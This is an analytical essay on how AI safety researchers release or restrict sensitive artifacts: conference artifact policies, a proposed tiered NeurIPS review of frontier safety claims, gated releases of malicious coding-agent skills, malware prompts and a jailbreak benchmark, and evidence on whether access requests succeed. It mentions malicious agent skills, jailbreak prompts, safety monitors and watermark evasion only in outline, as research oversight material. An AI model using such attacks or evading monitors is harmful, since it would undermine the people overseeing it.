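PoPETs lets authors skip the Available badge and apply for the other two if publication could endanger someone, as with a working exploit. It makes no such exception for authors who plan to sell their software, and suggests that they publish under a restrictive license or release a smaller prototype. It also refuses the Available badge to any artifact whose authors approve access requests by hand, which rules out many gated releases.

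Two other security conferences are more permissive about private code. The *Call for Artifacts* for the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) let authors submit proprietary models, data and code in 2026 without promising any public release. ACM's security conference, CCS, also opened its artifact evaluation to private material in 2025, according to its *Call for Artifacts*. But under the CCS *Call for Papers* for 2026, reviewers may reject a paper if they can't evaluate a central contribution because an artifact is missing without a convincing reason.

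| Rules | Will a committee evaluate a repository that stays private? | Badges it can earn | What secrecy can cost the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM 1.1, as applied by ICSE for 2027 | Yes | Artifacts Evaluated; Reproduced only through a later outside study | The Available badge |
| USENIX Security 2026 | Yes, if reviewers accept the reason for secrecy | Functional, Reproduced | Acceptance, if reviewers reject the reason |
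| IEEE S&P 2026 and 2027 | No, unless meaningful parts become public | None if everything stays private | All badges, but not acceptance |
| PoPETs 2027 | Only if release could endanger someone | Functional, Reproduced | The Available badge, or all badges if the reason is commercial |

These conferences also protect reviewers in ways that a team running its own release may not. USENIX and CCS require anonymous links without tracking, so that authors can't see which files a reviewer opens. Both freeze the artifacts shortly after the paper deadline, and CCS rejects papers whose authors change the files after that. At least during the review, this serves much the same purpose as a hash commitment. A CCS reviewer who shares an artifact or downloads it for personal use can be removed from the committee and banned from future service.

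Large AI systems don't fit these review procedures well. NDSS expects experiments to run on an ordinary desktop computer with eight processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, which is far too little for a monitor built on a large model. Researchers with such a monitor have to give reviewers access to a bigger machine. If an artifact needs a paid cloud service, PoPETs tells researchers to supply accounts with enough credit. When the machine belongs to the researchers, reviewers also have to trust that it is running the code they were shown.

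### The three-tier proposal for NeurIPS

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed a stricter system for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that the most consequential AI safety claims are often the hardest to check, which they call an "evidential inversion". They support this with a table that rates five kinds of claim, from image classification to systemic risk, but the ratings are largely their own judgment. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 AI developers and found that only 21% were directly verifiable from the information released with them. This supports the view that many claims can't be checked, but it doesn't show that they are harder to check than ordinary research claims, because the sample contains only AI developers' disclosures.

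The proposal covers "frontier AI safety claims", which are published claims about the safety or control of a highly capable general-purpose model that are likely to influence regulation, standards or purchasing. A model counts as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. A smaller model also counts if the paper tests whether it can help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks autonomously, copy itself or deceive people strategically. Vishwarupe and colleagues include these models whatever the tests find, so that authors can't avoid the rules by reporting that they found none of these abilities.

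To fall under the rules, a claim must also do more than report a number. The rules would exempt a descriptive result such as "The monitor catches 94% of harmful actions" but cover a conclusion such as "The monitor is good enough to let this model work unsupervised." Reviewers would look for such conclusions in the paper's abstract, conclusion and discussion of policy. This test is workable, but a company could easily avoid it by printing only the 94% in its paper and drawing the conclusion in a press release. It is also unclear whether the rules would cover a paper that tests for a dangerous ability and reports only a score, since it would meet the trigger but also qualify for the exemption for descriptive numbers.

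Each covered paper would include a claim inventory. For each safety claim, the authors would list the artifacts needed to evaluate it, request a level of disclosure, and describe the remaining uncertainty. The inventory would include the scope statement, which records what the authors tested and under what conditions. If that statement were missing or vague, reviewers would treat the claim as limited in scope, however much the authors had disclosed. USENIX and CCS already require appendices that list artifacts, but the NeurIPS inventory would tie each artifact to a particular claim.

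| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support | Label on the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, public | Release adds no material misuse, security, privacy or legal risk | Everything needed for a public rerun | An ordinary empirical conclusion | Publicly Reproducible |
| 2, controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is feasible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary and reasons for redactions | A strong but qualified conclusion | Confidentially Reviewed |
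| 3, restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public explanation of why | Background only | Restricted Claim |

The last tier is the most original part of the proposal because it requires more disclosure for stronger conclusions. USENIX can reject a paper over unexplained secrecy, and IEEE S&P can deny it a badge, but neither limits what the authors may conclude. Under the NeurIPS proposal, a team that refused all outside access to its monitor could still mention the 94% figure, but could not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or ready for release. A paper that depended on such an argument would not be suitable for NeurIPS as an empirical safety paper.

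The proposal is unclear about whether a company could use the second tier simply to protect a product. That tier is for artifacts whose release would create a material risk, and the panel could move a claim to the public tier if its artifacts weren't sensitive enough. Yet Vishwarupe and colleagues also list "proprietary but non-hazardous evaluation pipelines" among the cases that a single reviewer could handle within the second tier. PoPETs is much clearer on this point.

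The full panel would have five to seven members serving three-year terms. It would handle every second-tier claim involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, deception or systemic-risk thresholds. The main text limits membership to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes. An appendix adds researchers from independent evaluators such as METR, if no single frontier developer supplies most of the evaluator's funding.

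NeurIPS would introduce these changes over three years. In the first year, it would add five questions to its author checklist: whether the paper makes a frontier safety claim, which tier applies, whether the authors have supplied the prompts and scoring rules, what the scope is, and whether every number has a measure of uncertainty. In the second year, it would pilot the panel on at most five papers per review cycle. Labels and penalties would follow in the third year. Penalties would range from a request for revision, if authors justify their tier poorly, to rejection, if they claim the second tier in bad faith.

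The first year's checklist seems worth having even if the panel is never created. It needs no secure computers or confidentiality agreements, and most authors could answer the first question in minutes and stop there. It would also catch some common omissions. For example, the monitor paper would have to report the interval of 91.6% to 95.8% next to its 94%.

### The sample submission

Vishwarupe and colleagues include an invented submission to show how the second tier would work. According to its title, training a model called Frontier-7B to refuse dangerous requests reduces its "CBRN uplift", meaning the help it gives with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to below a critical threshold. If "7B" has its usual meaning of seven billion parameters, the model is far too small to meet the compute threshold. It would have to train on about 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces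 of words), by the common estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, so the paper is covered only because it reports a test of CBRN uplift.

The inventory lists three claims, one in each tier. The main claim, that the model stays below a level called "medium uplift" on 2,400 confidential prompts, goes to the panel. The second is that training changes the refusal rate on a public set of prompts from 71% to 94%, a difference of 23 percentage points with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 26.7. Anyone could rerun that test. (The sample calls this a reduction in refusals, but the numbers show an increase.) The third claim is that 90 days of monitoring in real use suggested no escalation of incidents. It may appear only as context because nobody outside can check it.

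The panel finds the main claim adequately supported, with the three caveats described earlier. The public summary also includes a promise of access for qualified researchers, but no procedure for obtaining it.

A careful reviewer should have raised a more basic problem, which is that the test can't support the title's claim that refusal training brought the model below the threshold. According to the scope statement, the authors tested a version of the model with its refusals relaxed and its other safeguards switched off. That is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, and the main claim looks stronger if the model stays below the threshold even then. But to show the effect of refusal training, the authors would need to compare the model with and without it on the confidential prompts. The panel's statement does not mention this problem, perhaps because the panel assesses the claims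 in the inventory and the title isn't one of them.

The panel also cautioned that the AI judge disagreed with most human raters on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, which the public summary counts among three "minor" gaps. Applied to all 2,400 prompts, 8% is 192 answers. Suppose medium uplift begins when 10% of answers are dangerously helpful, and the judge flagged 168 answers, or 7%. If all 192 disagreements were dangerous answers the judge missed, the true count would be 360, or 15%, which is above the threshold. If the judge's mistakes were evenly split between missed dangers and false alarms, the count would stay at 168. The sample doesn't show which way the judge erred or how close the result was to the threshold, so there is no way to tell whether the gap is minor.

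The scope statement adds to the confusion by listing the judge's error rate as "not estimated", while the panel cites an estimate that it treats as already acknowledged. Although this example is only an illustration, the panel is supposed to catch inconsistencies like these. They suggest that it should compare the inventory, the scope statement and the paper's conclusions line by line before it opens any private files.

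### How well the replies to objections hold up

Of the four main practical objections, leakage has the best answer. Few people would see the files, and only on the outside host's secure system, which logs their access. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking, the illustrative figure used earlier, the chance of at least one leak among seven members is about 3.4%, not counting the host's staff. Logs mostly help to find a leaker afterwards, so a dangerous enough file might still belong in the third tier.

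Capture is harder to prevent. Vishwarupe and colleagues rely on fixed terms, access logs and mandatory recusal for financial or professional ties. These rules address the obvious conflicts, but they miss an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for early access to its next model, because that dependence need not involve money. The funding rule is also loose. An organization could get 49% of its budget from one frontier developer and still supply panel members, although the recusal rule should keep them from reviewing that developer's own papers.

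To preserve anonymous peer review, the panel would receive a package without the authors' names, so members wouldn't know when to recuse themselves. The host or the conference chairs would have to check for conflicts of interest instead. Even then, a member who starts using a well-known company's model may quickly work out whose it is.

The proposal is also inconsistent about who does the reviewing. In one appendix, the NeurIPS panel examines the files on the host's computers and writes the public statement. In another, the host's own panel does both, and the NeurIPS panel then checks the statement. Under the second arrangement, the hosts' choice of reviewers matters at least as much as the NeurIPS membership rules. Vishwarupe and colleagues anticipate that some hosts may be more lenient than others. They would have the conference assign the host, so that authors can't choose a lenient one,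 and would publish measures of how consistently the hosts judge.

The panel would have an estimated 40 to 60 hours per paper, or roughly six to twelve hours per member. Even if it did nothing else, it would have only 1 to 1.5 minutes for each of the sample's 2,400 confidential prompts, so it would have to sample the prompts and rely on the authors' own scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets a few weeks of testing for its lowest level of assurance, so the panel's statement would not amount to an audit. Vishwarupe and colleagues state clearly that NeurIPS would not be certifying any model as safe.

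They would let capacity grow from the third year, with a full panel for the most consequential claims and a single reviewer or an outside partner for others. This seems reasonable, but the proposal doesn't specify what happens if six papers need the panel in the second year of the pilot. The sixth might have to wait, weaken its claim or go ahead unreviewed.

The reply about industry is the weakest. Critics might expect companies to stop submitting safety papers and publish on their own websites instead. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that a refusal to allow even confidential review is informative, and that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. The first point is fair, though a refusal could reflect a legal restriction as easily as a weak result. The second is an empirical claim for which they offer little evidence. They describe three well-known safety benchmarks, TruthfulQA, HarmBench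 and WildGuard, as "NeurIPS-family", but their bibliography places TruthfulQA at ACL and HarmBench at ICML, two other conferences. Many of the claims they worry about most also appear in companies' own reports, where NeurIPS rules don't apply.

USENIX Security introduced its open-science policy in 2025 and tightened it in 2026, so someone could count its papers with company authors before and after. A sharp fall would support the critics, although AI companies might find NeurIPS harder to give up than security companies find USENIX Security.

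### The response so far

No venue, including NeurIPS, appears to have responded publicly to the proposal. Vishwarupe and colleagues aimed it at the NeurIPS position paper track, which received 969 submissions in 2026, according to NeurIPS, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence about the proposal's merits.

NeurIPS did take a different step on reproducibility that year by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running program for papers that retest published results, an official track of the conference. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), authors must first get their paper accepted by the journal TMLR, and the challenge's committee then selects some accepted papers for presentation. Failed replications are as welcome as successful ones. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* strongly recommends that authors share their code but does not require it. For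 2027, by contrast, USENIX Security stopped accepting papers submitted specifically as replications.

The new track could encourage more people to test safety claims, since a researcher who spends months on a failed replication now has a prominent place to present it. But the track doesn't give anyone access to a private repository, so a researcher without the team's help would still have to rebuild the monitor from its published description.

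## How AI safety researchers restrict their releases

Conference rules give researchers considerable freedom in how they share risky material. For recent AI safety papers, some researchers have posted everything, some vet applicants themselves, and others leave the vetting to an outside organization. Researchers usually describe in their papers what access they offer, but there is much less evidence that anyone has used it.

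### What a gate adds when most material is open

In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen collections of prompts for testing whether AI models refuse to write malicious code. They classified all thirteen as open from their first release, with no request form or approval step. None documented a way to ask for material to be taken down, and five had no explicit license in the places Young and Moody checked.

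The result is uniform partly because of the review's selection criteria. A collection qualified only if it was public or its paper described it in some detail, so a private collection with a thin description would have been excluded. For three of the thirteen collections, the review lists only a preprint page as the place of distribution, so a reader can't tell from the review where to download the prompts. The review is good evidence that openness is normal among the collections researchers know about, but it can't show how much material teams keep private.

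Young and Moody see the lack of gated access as a gap. They recommend that authors consider gating collections that elicit working malware, and they offer their own prompt bank as a model, disclosing that they wrote both papers. But the bank is an odd choice for gating because all 1,554 of its prompts come from four of the thirteen open collections. Its labels are also meant to be public, so a determined outsider could probably rebuild much of the gated file from the originals.

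The gate therefore restricts access only to a sorted, convenient copy. Young and Moody describe gating as a source of friction against "bulk mirroring by adversarial users", which is a modest and reasonable aim. The bank also contains only requests for malware, which are much less dangerous than malware itself.

The takedown policy in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* could affect later checks more than its approval requirement does. The creators of any of the four source collections can ask the maintainers to remove their prompts, and the maintainers promise to delete the text within 30 days. The labels and identifiers would stay. Two sources with no explicit license together supply 793 of the 1,554 prompts. If the creators of both asked for removal, about half the prompt text would be gone, and newly approved applicants could not check whether the labels on those prompts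 were right.

### A password that anyone can read

Some researchers worry less about misuse than about their data ending up in a model's training set. They can easily guard against this by putting the data in an encrypted archive and the password in the README, a repository's public page of instructions. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, uses this method.

Encrypting an archive and putting the password in the README helps keep the data out of AI training sets. Developers collect training data with crawlers, programs that copy huge numbers of web pages and files without anyone reading them. A crawler can copy plain text and may also unpack an ordinary zip file, but it gets only scrambled bytes from an encrypted archive unless someone has programmed it to find and enter the password. A human visitor can get the password from the README and open the archive in under a minute.

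Access to this release is still public. Nobody approves visitors, and the authors don't even get the list of names that Hugging Face's automatic gate would provide. The password therefore doesn't stop anyone who wants to misuse the data.

Encrypting an archive with a public password protects the test questions inside only against careless collection of training data. A developer who wants the questions can open the archive, and so can an AI agent that follows the setup instructions. If one user posts an unpacked copy elsewhere, ordinary crawlers can collect it. The password can also hinder legitimate users. After readers objected that a set of deliberately harmful training data was online as plain text, its creators encrypted it and put the password in a setup command, where at least one interested person failed to find it.

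### When the authors decide who gets in

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with more obviously dangerous material in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They studied "skills", add-ons that give AI coding agents new instructions and scripts. They picked out 4,287 suspicious skills from 98,380 in two online registries, ran them in isolation, and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The release statement of one paper on malicious skills follows the USENIX open-science policy. The labels, detection software and analysis scripts are public, with a permanent copy on Zenodo. The full malicious skills are available only on request, and the paper omits the publishers' names and repository addresses. *MaliciousSkillBench* releases the same kind of material without restricting access.

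To get the full skills, an applicant must provide:

- an institutional affiliation and a verifiable email address from a university or security company;
- a short description of the intended research;
- a promise not to redistribute the files;
- an acknowledgment of how far the registries have got with removing the skills.

Liu and colleagues review each request themselves and send successful applicants a link that expires. They describe no way to appeal a refusal. The researchers who built the prompt bank also review requests themselves, but they give applicants less guidance and don't explain how someone proves that they are a "bona fide" researcher.

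Of the four conditions for the skills, only the first is difficult to meet. It would exclude a capable independent researcher but admit a careless student with a university address. Still, the list's one considerable strength is that none of its conditions gives the authors a say in what an applicant publishes, so a critic who gets the files can report that the labels are wrong.

Access matters here because the public software can't reproduce the original result. All 157 skills have since disappeared from the registries or their indexes, and a later count found that the registries had grown more than twelvefold, so anyone who runs the software today will search a different collection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and promise other researchers only a "comparable" set of results.

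Even an approved applicant could check only part of the study. Liu and colleagues sampled 10% of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed, and judged that 93.2% of the sample contained malicious code that had not activated during the test. If that rate holds for the rest, there were about 3,850 dormant malicious skills, almost 25 times the number in the headline. This may be the study's most alarming claim, but an outsider would have trouble finding the skills behind the 93.2%, because the request process covers the full malicious samples and Liu and colleagues don't provide a frozen copy of every intermediate candidate.

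The registries' maintainers have provided one outside check. Liu and colleagues sent them evidence on all 157 skills before publication, and the maintainers removed or delisted every one. Liu and colleagues treat the removals as independent validation. The removals are some evidence, since the maintainers could have rejected a report, but a cautious maintainer might well remove a reported skill without studying it closely.

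The abstracts of these two papers overstate what readers can download, so a count of open releases based on abstracts would wrongly include both. Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that the dataset and detection software are publicly available, and mention only in later sections that access is restricted. The prompt bank's abstract describes the code and labels as openly released, although the repository was still private.

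### Leaving the decision to someone else

The most developed access scheme comes from biosecurity, so its lessons apply only partly to AI safety tools. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and its results appeared in *Science*. Some of the data and code might help someone evade that software.

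The scheme began with a disagreement during peer review. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and one of the paper's authors, recalled on a Microsoft podcast that the team had left sensitive details out of the manuscript and explained why, but the reviewers asked for some of them anyway. The team then arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, to hold the material and decide who may have it, and *Science* accepted this.

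The published paper is open and contains much more information than the preprint of December 2024. IBBIS controls three further tiers:

| Tier | What it contains | Why the team restricted it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences | The altered protein sequences used in the tests | They would save an attacker the work of producing them |
| Sequences with results | The same sequences, with a record of which ones the screening software flagged | An attacker could see which ones got through |
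| Code | The complete software for producing and testing sequences | It would give an attacker the whole process ready-made |

The team decided what to restrict by asking how much each item would add to what an attacker could already do with public tools. This is a better test than asking whether an item is dangerous in itself, and the team found that it could publish more as a result. The same test would be useful for the prompt bank, which would probably not add much.

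According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms. Before signing, a researcher who wants to check the paper should confirm that those terms allow them to publish a rerun that fails to reproduce its results.

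Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said on the podcast that IBBIS aims to give most people access and to define clearly what would disqualify someone. Applicants without a recognizable institution can explain why they don't have one. Anyone IBBIS refuses gets a list of reasons and can dispute them. This process improves on the access controls run by authors, but IBBIS reviews the disputes itself. Navaie's proposal for alignment research would send appeals to a new committee.

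IBBIS is also not fully independent of the paper. Alexanian, who works there, is one of its authors, so the organization that controls the evidence has a staff member with a stake in the result. Microsoft, where Horvitz and the lead author work, helped design the scheme and endowed it. An endowment gives a funder less influence than a grant renewed every year, and the expert committee puts some distance between the authors and each decision. Still, a critic of the paper would prefer a gatekeeper with no connection to it.

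The IBBIS scheme has better plans for the future than the other releases. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and must pass it to another trusted organization if it can no longer run the program. Access to the skills study and the prompt bank depends on their authors continuing to answer requests, and academics change jobs and lose email addresses.

Bruce Wittmann, the lead author, recalled that the team wrote the first paper within a month and expanded the work within two, then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to release and how. This took so long partly because the team was the first to do it. Later teams could copy the tiers and the agreement, and Alexanian said that IBBIS was already talking to others about doing so. A small team with a safety monitor to publish would hardly have the resources to start from scratch.

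### Evidence kept for auditors

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, comes closer to a reviewer-only release. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how well eight AI models keep to their safety rules when prompts are designed to get around them. MLCommons publishes each model's overall grade, the scoring rubric and the measured error rates of the automated judge that scored the answers. It withholds the attack prompts, the code that produces them, and the judge's component models, instructions and decision thresholds.

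It also stores the models' answers, the human ratings and the scoring records. "Authorized auditors" and trusted researchers may see this evidence under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues don't explain how someone becomes authorized, what makes a researcher trusted, or what a rejected applicant can do. A company that disliked its grade and a critic who thought the grade too generous would both have to ask MLCommons for access.

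AI safety researchers who withhold their prompts do so partly to prevent misuse and partly to keep developers from training models on them. These concerns justify hiding the prompts from the public but are weak reasons to hide them from an auditor who has no model to promote.

Maple and colleagues have a different reason for withholding how each model did on each type of harm. The judge's error rate is still above their target, and they started from only 24 prompts per type. They intend to publish these results once they can give proper margins of error. This is a sensible rule, and more teams should follow it. However, the same judge produced the overall grades that they did publish. Averaging over more prompts reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct the judge's consistent mistakes.

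An auditor would learn most from examining the judge. In the only review that Maple and colleagues report, an MLCommons member organization examined the implementation of the attacks. They also argue that verification should rest on independent review as well as developers' own statements. A review of one component by one member organization is a start, but it falls well short of that standard.

### Public code and a secret key

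Google's SynthID shows that a team can publish its code and still keep outsiders from checking the deployed tool. SynthID puts a hidden watermark in the output of AI models so that software can later recognize it. Google DeepMind described the text version in *Nature* in October 2024 and released the code publicly.

The text watermark depends on a secret key. As the model writes, the software uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate for the next word a set of scores that look random, and it favors candidates with high scores. A detector with the same key checks a passage by recomputing the scores and averaging them. If each score is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, ordinary text should average about 0.5 and watermarked text somewhat more. If a passage yields 1,000 independent scores with an average of 0.55, that average is about 3.2 standard errors above 0.5, which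 would rarely happen by chance. With the wrong key, even a watermarked passage should average close to 0.5, because its scores look random.

Outside researchers can seriously test the method with the public code by watermarking text from their own models with their own keys, editing it, and measuring how often the watermark survives. But they can't find out how often Google recognizes text from its AI model, Gemini, because they don't have Google's key. They also can't rerun the experiment in the *Nature* paper that used ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses to check that the watermark didn't reduce quality.

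In May 2025, Google announced SynthID Detector, a website that checks text, images, audio and video for its SynthID watermark. It gave access to early testers first and opened a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. In November 2025, it also let users of the Gemini app check images. Someone with access to the detector could submit passages of known origin and count the misses and false alarms without seeing the watermarking key, much as a reviewer can test a monitor on new cases without reading its code.

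Google has reason to be careful about who gets the text detector, because someone with unlimited use could keep editing a passage until the detector no longer found the watermark. Capping the number of checks per user would reduce this risk and still allow a useful test, since a few hundred passages are enough to estimate a rough error rate.

### Offers of access and evidence of use

Little use has been reported for the four releases with restricted files. A paper can offer access without anyone applying for it, and an applicant who is approved may not check the paper's claim.

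| Release | Who decides | What an applicant must show | After a refusal | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt bank (*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*) | The authors | That they are a genuine researcher with a defensive purpose | No appeal described | The authors' own follow-up papers |
| Malicious skills (Liu and colleagues) | The authors | Affiliation, work email, purpose and two undertakings | No appeal described | No outside requests reported; registries acted on the evidence sent to them |
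| DNA-screening study (Microsoft) | An expert committee at IBBIS | Identity, affiliation or a reason for having none, and purpose | Reasons given, which the applicant can dispute | None reported at launch |
| Jailbreak benchmark (Maple and colleagues) | MLCommons | Status as an authorized auditor or trusted researcher | No appeal described | One review by a member organization |

Researchers usually write a release statement before anyone can apply for access, so they have no requests to report. The lack of reported outcomes is therefore not evidence that applicants don't get access. Studies from other fields that count successful requests are a better guide to what applicants should expect.

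Each gatekeeper could easily publish an annual count of requests, approvals and refusals, along with the typical waiting time and a list of any resulting papers. None of this would reveal anything dangerous. IBBIS is best placed to do this because it has a standing committee and permanent funding. If it reported 20 approvals and no published reruns, readers would know that researchers can get access, but not whether the results hold up.

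People do use confidential material when they have a strong reason to. Before the DNA-screening study was published, its authors privately shared their test sequences with manufacturers, who ran them through their own screening software. The software missed many of the sequences, and its developers used the results to improve it. The manufacturers had every reason to look closely because they relied on the software. But they were partners in the research, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the manufacturers, is an author of the paper.

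## Studies of whether access on request is granted

Authors who promise to share research material on request usually don't, at least in medicine, where most of the evidence comes from. Requests seem to succeed more often in computer security, but researchers there have counted very few. Nobody appears to have tested how often requests for AI safety tools succeed.

The largest test comes from Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*. They looked at papers that BioMed Central published in January 2019 and found 1,792 whose authors offered data on request, in some cases only with a third party's permission. In early 2021 they emailed all the corresponding authors and sent one reminder to those who didn't answer. Only 122 authors, or 6.8%, supplied the data.

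Most of the failed requests, 1,461 of them, got no reply, and another 77 emails bounced. Nearly half of the 254 authors who replied sent their data.

Twenty-two authors asked for a confidentiality or data transfer agreement before they would share data, which makes their replies directly relevant to reviewer-only releases. Only eight of them then supplied data, according to Gabelica's doctoral thesis, *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications* (2021). Ten stopped answering after the researchers had signed and returned the agreement. One wanted the signature of the university's rector, and another signed the agreement and then reported that an ethics committee advised against sharing. Twenty-two cases are too few to show that asking for an agreement lowers the chance of success, but a reviewer who has a signed agreement may still not get access.

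### Results in other studies

In *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility* (2018), Stodden and colleagues tested a rule at the journal *Science* that authors must share data and code with anyone who asks. They obtained material for 44% of 204 randomly chosen papers, including 24 whose authors had already posted everything, as The Scientist reported. They emailed requests for the other 180 papers and received something for 65, a success rate of 36%. About a quarter of the authors they emailed never replied. Others asked for reasons, made promises they didn't keep, or pointed to supplementary files that the researchers had already seen, according to a summary in *Replicability or reproducibility?*, a paper on computational neuroscience.

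*Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2023) reviewed 105 studies of sharing in medicine. Between 0% and 37% of requests for data succeeded across twelve studies, and between 0% and 23% of requests for code across five. The review didn't calculate an overall success rate because the studies covered journals with different policies and asked for different kinds of data. It pooled request results only for journals that require authors to share when asked. The success rate there was 21%, but this figure comes from three studies and has a 95% interval from 4% to 47%.

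These studies don't clearly show how much a promise to share raises the chance of getting data. Hamilton and colleagues found that success rates for data requests ranged from 0% to 100% when authors had promised data on request, and from 0% to 30% when the paper didn't mention availability. Small samples probably account for some of that spread. In an earlier study of 619 anesthesiology trials, described in Gabelica's thesis, one of the 24 authors whose papers had a data-sharing statement sent data, compared with 23 of the other 595. Both rates are about 4%, though 24 authors are too few to rule out a real difference.

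Hamilton and colleagues also asked the researchers behind 40 studies of data sharing for their complete data, and got it from 20, a higher rate than for most researchers. Eight didn't respond and five couldn't find the data.

More recently, for *Data sharing statements* (2025), Archer, Barks and colleagues emailed 419 authors of clinical papers that offered data on request, asking whether they were able and willing to share it, and when. In their abstract, they report that 31% "ultimately provided access", but they never asked anyone to prepare or send anything. The 31% refers to the 43 authors who agreed without conditions, out of 137 who replied. Those 43 make up 10% of everyone contacted, and some of them might not have followed through. Another 49 were willing to share once certain conditions were met.

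Two other groups needed data for their own research. *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* asked 118 authors of medical reviews for a data file and code, and 22 supplied at least some of it. The wait averaged 37 days and was as long as 83, which would be a problem for a reviewer with a conference deadline. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* combined studies of an assessment method and obtained data for 33 of 102 papers.

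| Study | Requests | Authors who replied | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabelica and colleagues | 1,792 | 14% | 6.8% |
| Archer and colleagues | 419 | 33% | 10% agreed unconditionally; nobody had to send data |
| *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* | 118 | 23% | 19% |
| *Comparative judgement as a research tool* | 102 | At least 75% | 32% |
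| Stodden and colleagues | 180 | 74% | 36% |
| Hamilton and colleagues, own requests | 40 | 80% | 50% |

Archer and colleagues didn't ask for data. Across the other studies, the share of authors who replied varies almost sixfold, from 14% to 80%, while the share of repliers who then delivered varies only about twofold, from 43% to 81%. Much of the difference between the studies therefore seems to come from how many authors replied.

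### Requests in computer security

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, went through 2,009 papers from four conferences held between 2013 and 2023. They found artifacts for 579. Some of these required permission, and the team got most of them by asking. They could not get two, one because the contact email address no longer existed.

This is a much better record than in medicine, but Olszewski and colleagues don't report how many requests they made. If two failed and most succeeded, they made at least five. Three successes out of five would be a success rate of 60% (95% interval about 23% to 88%), while two failures out of 40 would be a success rate of 95%.

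The team also found 56 broken links to code repositories, more than half of them for papers from the previous four years, so a public link can stop working soon after publication. Broken links made many more artifacts unavailable to the team than failed requests did, partly because so few artifacts needed a request.

It is even harder to calculate a success rate from an earlier study by the same group. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski et al., 2023) examined 744 machine-learning papers from the four leading security conferences. At the end of the study, about 1% were still marked "request access" (six papers in the study's chart), and some of the requests had been waiting for months. Whenever an author granted access, the researchers moved the paper into the "code available" group, so the successful requests can't be counted. Six failures would mean a 40% success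 rate if the researchers had made ten requests, and 90% if they had made sixty.

The same study includes cases where reviewers had access but the next group that wanted to check the work did not. Sensitive user data from two papers had gone only to the USENIX artifact committee, so Olszewski and colleagues left both papers out when they rechecked the committee's badges. For some other papers, the download instructions relied on permissions that committee members had and the public did not.

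Newer security evidence adds only one request. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 187 papers on reverse engineering computer chips and found 30 separate artifacts. Part of one artifact was offered on request, but the researchers asked for it and never got an answer.

### Why the results differ

The security researchers were often asking for something easier to provide. Olszewski and colleagues (2025) counted an artifact only if the paper linked to code or data, so a request-only artifact in their sample was probably already online, and someone only had to grant access. A medical researcher who gets an email about a two-year-old paper may have to find the files, remove patients' details and explain what each column means. No study has separated the effect of this extra work from other effects, but it is probably large, and it is a reason to keep a private repository ready rather than promise to prepare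 the files later.

Personal data is another difference. Hamilton and colleagues estimated that researchers working with human participants were 56% less likely to share their data publicly than other researchers. That estimate is about public release, and the effect of privacy on requests is harder to measure. In Gabelica's thesis, 18 authors, about 1% of those contacted, cited patient consent, ethics rules or privacy. Many of the authors who didn't reply may have had the same concern, but privacy can't explain every failure. In *A review of available software for adaptive clinical trial design*, researchers looked for code that statisticians use to plan trials, which shouldn't contain medical records. Hamilton and colleagues list none of the study's 22 requests for code as successful.

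Sharing customs also vary between fields. Slightly more than half of authors in three political science journals shared their data, according to *Data Access, Transparency, and Replication* (2018), although none of the journals had a binding rule. In *Care to share?*, an experiment with social scientists who had used a large European survey, 57% of 1,028 authors replied to a request for their code. That is four times the reply rate that Gabelica and colleagues got, though a reply doesn't necessarily include code. A sizable share of the social scientists didn't know what "research code" meant, so a request can fail because the author doesn't understand it.

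Authors' responses probably depend on who asks and why. The comparative judgement team were specialists writing to other specialists in a small field, and at least three quarters of the authors replied. Gabelica and colleagues wanted to find out whether people would share, which gives a busy author little reason to help. One author refused to prepare files for researchers who had no interest in the data itself, and another asked, "What advantage will I get from sharing?" None of these studies compares how authors treat friendly and critical requesters. This is a serious gap for AI safety tools, because the most important request may come from someone who doubts the result.

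Dead email addresses seem to explain less of the effect of time since publication than one might expect. In the four medical studies that report a figure, between 3% and 7% of emails bounced. The neuroimaging study *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* looked for new addresses when emails bounced, but Gabelica and colleagues didn't. Doing so would have raised their success rate only from 6.8% to 11%, even if all 77 authors whose emails bounced had received the request and sent their data.

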